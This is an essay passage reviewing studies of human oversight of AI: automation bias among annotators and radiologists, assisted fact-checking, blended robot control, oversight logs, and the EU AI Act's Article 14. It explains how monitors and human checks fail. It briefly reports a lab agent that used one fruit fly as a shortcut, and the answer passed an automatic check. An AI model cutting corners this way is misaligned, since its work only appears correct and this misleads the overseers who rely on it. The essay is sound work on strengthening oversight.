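Reducing assistance also has drawbacks. In tests of a robot arm that takes voice and joystick commands, *Assistron* (2026) found that people who were slower with the joystick alone saved more time with assistance (a correlation of 0.76). This is partly expected, because slower people have more time to save, but they would still lose the most time if assistance were capped for everyone. The robot also worked without any input 43.5% of the time, which could matter a great deal to someone who tires quickly.

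Nagarajan accepts that some users may deliberately choose speed over detailed control. Designers could therefore let people decide in advance which actions a system must ask about first. This takes less effort than supervising every action. Someone using a robot to help them eat might want it to ask before every bite at lunch but, by the evening, only before serving something new.

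## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

When an AI asks a person before acting, this protects her control only if the answer is her own. Human oversight of AI also depends on people giving their own answers. A company may have a moderator check an AI's labels on threatening posts, and a hospital may have a radiologist confirm an AI's reading of a scan. Both rely on the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes. If software also suggests the reviewer's answer, she may catch fewer mistakes than people assume.

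The argument for this worry has four steps:

1. Oversight counts a person's judgement as a separate check on the AI.
2. The check is useful only so far as she doesn't make the same mistakes as the AI.
3. When an AI drafts, ranks or completes her judgement, she becomes more likely to make its mistakes.
4. The record shows that she approved the result but not how she reached it, so nobody notices that the check has weakened.

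Suppose an AI mislabels 100 of 1,000 posts. A moderator who reads the posts without seeing the labels might catch 70 of the mistakes, leaving 30. If she sees each label first, she might catch only 40, leaving 60. The log would contain 1,000 human decisions in both cases, so that count wouldn't reveal the difference.

The first step isn't true of all oversight, because sometimes an organisation mainly wants someone who can stop the machine or answer for the result. But even a person with a stop button has to judge when to press it. The second step doesn't require complete independence, since two doctors who trained together share some blind spots, but a second opinion still helps. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much assistance changes people's judgements and whether it improves them.

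### Do people adopt the machine's judgement?

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid annotators. In the main experiment, annotators labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while a control group saw none.

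Without suggestions, annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 picked. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Annotators who knew the suggestions came from AI accepted them about as often as those who didn't. The suggestions saved no time, though the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

This changed what the data seemed to show. Unaided annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, but annotators with suggestions applied it to 19. A health department that read the assisted labels would conclude that data mattered far more to New Yorkers' vaccination decisions than the unaided labels suggested.

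The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4 may have identified themes that the annotators missed. Schroeder and colleagues also gave one group suggestions from Meta's Llama model. It would help to know whether that group also moved towards GPT-4's labels. If it did, that would suggest that both models were identifying real themes.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggested ratings that appeared to come from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Psychologists call such undue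 reliance on a machine's advice automation bias.

Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) resisted bad advice more often. They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assessments. The risk when the AI is wrong must be higher, because the 560 include assessments where it was right.

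Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were paid online workers doing tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The radiologists are a serious exception, since reading mammograms is their job.

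Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked at what makes people accept wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors themselves. Participants who had to type in the right figure each time they rejected a suggestion missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and the chance of a bonus made no difference.

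Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. If this holds elsewhere, human reviewers will tend to catch the mistakes that a simple program could also find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The third step of the argument is therefore often true, but figures for radiologists may not apply to moderators.

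### Can assistance make overseers better?

Help that changes a person's judgment may also improve it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using a task close to real oversight. People recruited online checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. Individuals working unaided were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among them and 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with access to a search engine.

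On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, people were more accurate than it was (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then gave new groups different kinds of help with the hard sentences. Search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This help made people more accurate when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong.

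When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they scored 84% to 86% if the AI was right, compared with 71.3% unaided, but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. An assistant can therefore help an overseer without taking over her judgement, at least if it finds evidence and leaves the conclusion to her.

When the human raters had evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. But Jain and colleagues compared this with an earlier round in which people worked unaided, and some of the later raters had taken part in previous rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a final round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made people do worse than working alone. An organisation that tested its assistant only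 once, on new staff, could harm the judgement of experienced staff.

Assistance can also come after a person has made up her mind. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference where researchers review one another's papers. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Anthropic's model Claude. About an hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system pointed out comments that were vague, rude or already answered in the paper, and the reviewer could ignore this feedback.

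Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The feedback had no significant effect on the average change in reviewers' scores or on the paper acceptance rate (32.3% against 30.8%).

The design probably helped reviewers keep their own verdicts. The system did not receive their scores, and it suggested only clearer versions of criticisms they had already made. However, the 89% comes from reviews in which the reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions, and a clearer review isn't necessarily more accurate. The reviewers were also judging other researchers' work, so the experiment doesn't show whether such feedback would help people catch an AI's mistakes.

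### What the log leaves out

The fourth step is the easiest to defend. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and on 38% when those labels were already highlighted on screen. Researchers usually take agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, so anyone who received only the final labels would trust the assisted ones more.

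A log can also record a decision when the person had almost no choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Software left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. People with one available action chose correctly more often than the others, but felt less responsible for a crash that the researchers had made unavoidable.

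People who could choose between two actions felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six, even though the software had already ruled out the other four. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, such as one sensible action and one that nobody would take. The overseer might then accept responsibility for a decision the software had made, and the log would list that decision as hers.

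### When a model learns from itself

Companies use human judgements to train and test AI, so an unnoticed mistake can affect later models. Beck and colleagues warn of a cycle in which people accept a model's errors and the next model learns from them. For example, if a model mislabelled 20 of 100 posts and reviewers corrected six, the other 14 mistakes would enter the next training set as human-approved labels, and the new model would learn to repeat them.

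The same problem can make a model look better in tests. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

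Training on a mixture of human and machine actions can still be useful if the researchers know what they are mixing. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) taught robot arms by having people step in when the arm went wrong. In the usual method, HG-DAgger, the person takes over completely and the robot learns from her commands. In BlenDAgger, the arm blends her command with its own policy's and learns from the action it executes. Her command gets more weight when she pushes harder, when her command differs from the policy's, or when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. The assistance weight (α) averaged 0.50 while experienced demonstrators were correcting the robot.

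After five rounds of training, a robot taught with BlenDAgger scooped almonds into a bag by itself in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger. It put a can away in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and two of the researchers supplied the corrections. When 14 novices supplied them instead, BlenDAgger was better in three out of four comparisons, but both methods improved the robot less.

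The researchers also had a simulated arm carry out the blended action while learning only from the human part. In a coffee-making task, this version succeeded less often in every round, though by the last round the gap had narrowed to 23% against 27%, which could be chance. The human part alone might teach less because a person may push left only to cancel the arm's pull to the right. A robot that copied her push without the pull would go too far left.

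This kind of training doesn't depend on treating the blend as the person's own choice. Smith and colleagues wanted a robot that could put a can in a cupboard, so they tested whether it could do that alone. A robot that had only become more like its earlier self would have failed the test.

The same data would mislead anyone who wanted to learn what people prefer. If a woman pushes towards the canteen while the software pulls towards the cup, the arm may move towards the space between them. If this movement is logged as her choice, she will seem to have wanted neither object, or to have partly wanted both. The wheelchair user who steered left of a pillar would appear to have driven straight at it. Blended actions would also inflate any measure of how well the robot's policy agrees with people, because the policy partly determines each action recorded as human.

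Smith and colleagues count it as an advantage that blended corrections were 14% more similar to the robot's existing training data. That is reasonable when the existing data show roughly the right way to do the task. But if a user wants the robot to learn a route it has never taken, blending would remove part of what she is trying to teach it.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

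Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The original dates therefore no longer reliably show whether the article applies to a particular system.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Telling annotators that suggestions came from AI made little difference, and warnings did not protect writers from opinionated assistants. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that people keep the skill to oversee a task by practising it, but AI increasingly does the task for them. The law can give an overseer the power to intervene without ensuring that she still knows when to use it. The article offers little direct evidence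 that overseers are losing their skills, though the fact-checkers who improved with practice support the idea that practice matters.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, criticise Article 14 for taking a simplistic view of how people and machines work together. They distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route and the driver can only accept or reject it. In an endpoint action, she chooses at the end from several routes. In an involved interaction, she and the planner go back and forth about when to leave, where to stop and which roads to take.

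The classification depends on how often the machine makes a "real query", a request whose answer can change which results are possible. By this test, a robot arm at α = 1 is under trivial monitoring, even if its user moves the joystick constantly, because she can only stop it. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety because each query reveals something about what the machine is doing, but they also argue that it makes responsibility harder to assign.

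However, a query to a human can be real even if the machine suggests the answer. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators could change any label, but their labels still came to resemble GPT-4's. Chiodo and colleagues list automation bias among the ways such arrangements fail. Adding more queries won't help much if each one comes with a suggestion.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control is used before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight mostly involves detecting failures, correcting them or creating incentives to avoid them. A driver who resists a lane assistant is exercising control, and an investigator who later reads the car's log is conducting oversight. If the log contains only the combined steering angle, the investigator may fail even though the driver did her part well. Manheim and Homewood argue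 that all oversight depends on being able to detect failures, and that saying there is a human in the loop doesn't show that anyone can detect them.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 publication from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe four things that overseers of AI agents need: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. They argue that companies tend to provide a means of intervention, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and observation that someone would need to decide when to press it.

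In one example from their fieldwork in a biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only by examining how the agent had worked.

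Such examination can take a lot of effort. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, over a simple question about presidents' birthplaces. An overseer might sensibly ask another AI to summarise the messages, but her judgement would then depend on what the summary left out. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, though Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent when an agent is usually right.

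These accounts cover where a person can affect the result, when she acts and what she needs to know, but none of them measures how much of her judgement came from a machine.

### Practical requirements

Oversight first requires recording the person's command separately from the executed action. For a robot or car, the log should include the person's input, the machine's contribution and the assistance weight. For a label or written judgement, it should include the suggestion, whether the person saw it before answering, and their final answer. Organisations could then replay commands without assistance and keep assisted labels out of tests of the model that suggested them. Smith and colleagues needed both parts of each action to compare training on the blended action with training on the human part alone. None of these studies tested whether such records help overseers catch more mistakes.

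Organisations should also collect some judgements before showing any suggestion. If a project has 10,000 quotes, annotators could label a random 5% unaided. This would take each annotator about seven and a half hours at the 54 seconds per quote that Schroeder and colleagues' control group took. The difference between the aided and unaided labels would show how much the suggestions influenced people's judgements, as it did in that experiment. Judging first may also reduce undue reliance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. The pathology experts judged first and usually kept to their own view, but that comparison can't show whether the order mattered because no group saw the AI's estimate first.

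When overseers do need help, the assistant should be independent of the system under review. This is the least tested requirement. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of assistance but did not compare an independent assistant with one that shared the reviewed system's weaknesses. Using another company's model may not ensure independence. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama's labels agreed with GPT-4's more closely (F1 score of 0.62) than either model's labels agreed with those of unaided people. An organisation would have to test both systems on cases with known answers to see whether they make the same mistakes.

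Showing people evidence instead of a verdict has better support, but in Jain and colleagues' study the benefit disappeared as people gained experience. Organisations that use this approach should therefore compare it with unaided work again from time to time.

They could also plant known errors among the cases that overseers review. Beck and colleagues did this to find out which mistakes people miss, and Dratsch and colleagues did it with radiologists, but neither tested it as a routine safeguard. An organisation could use the planted errors to estimate how many of the AI's errors its overseers let through, which it can't do from the log. Someone would have to remove the planted errors afterwards, or those the overseers missed would enter the next training set with human approval.
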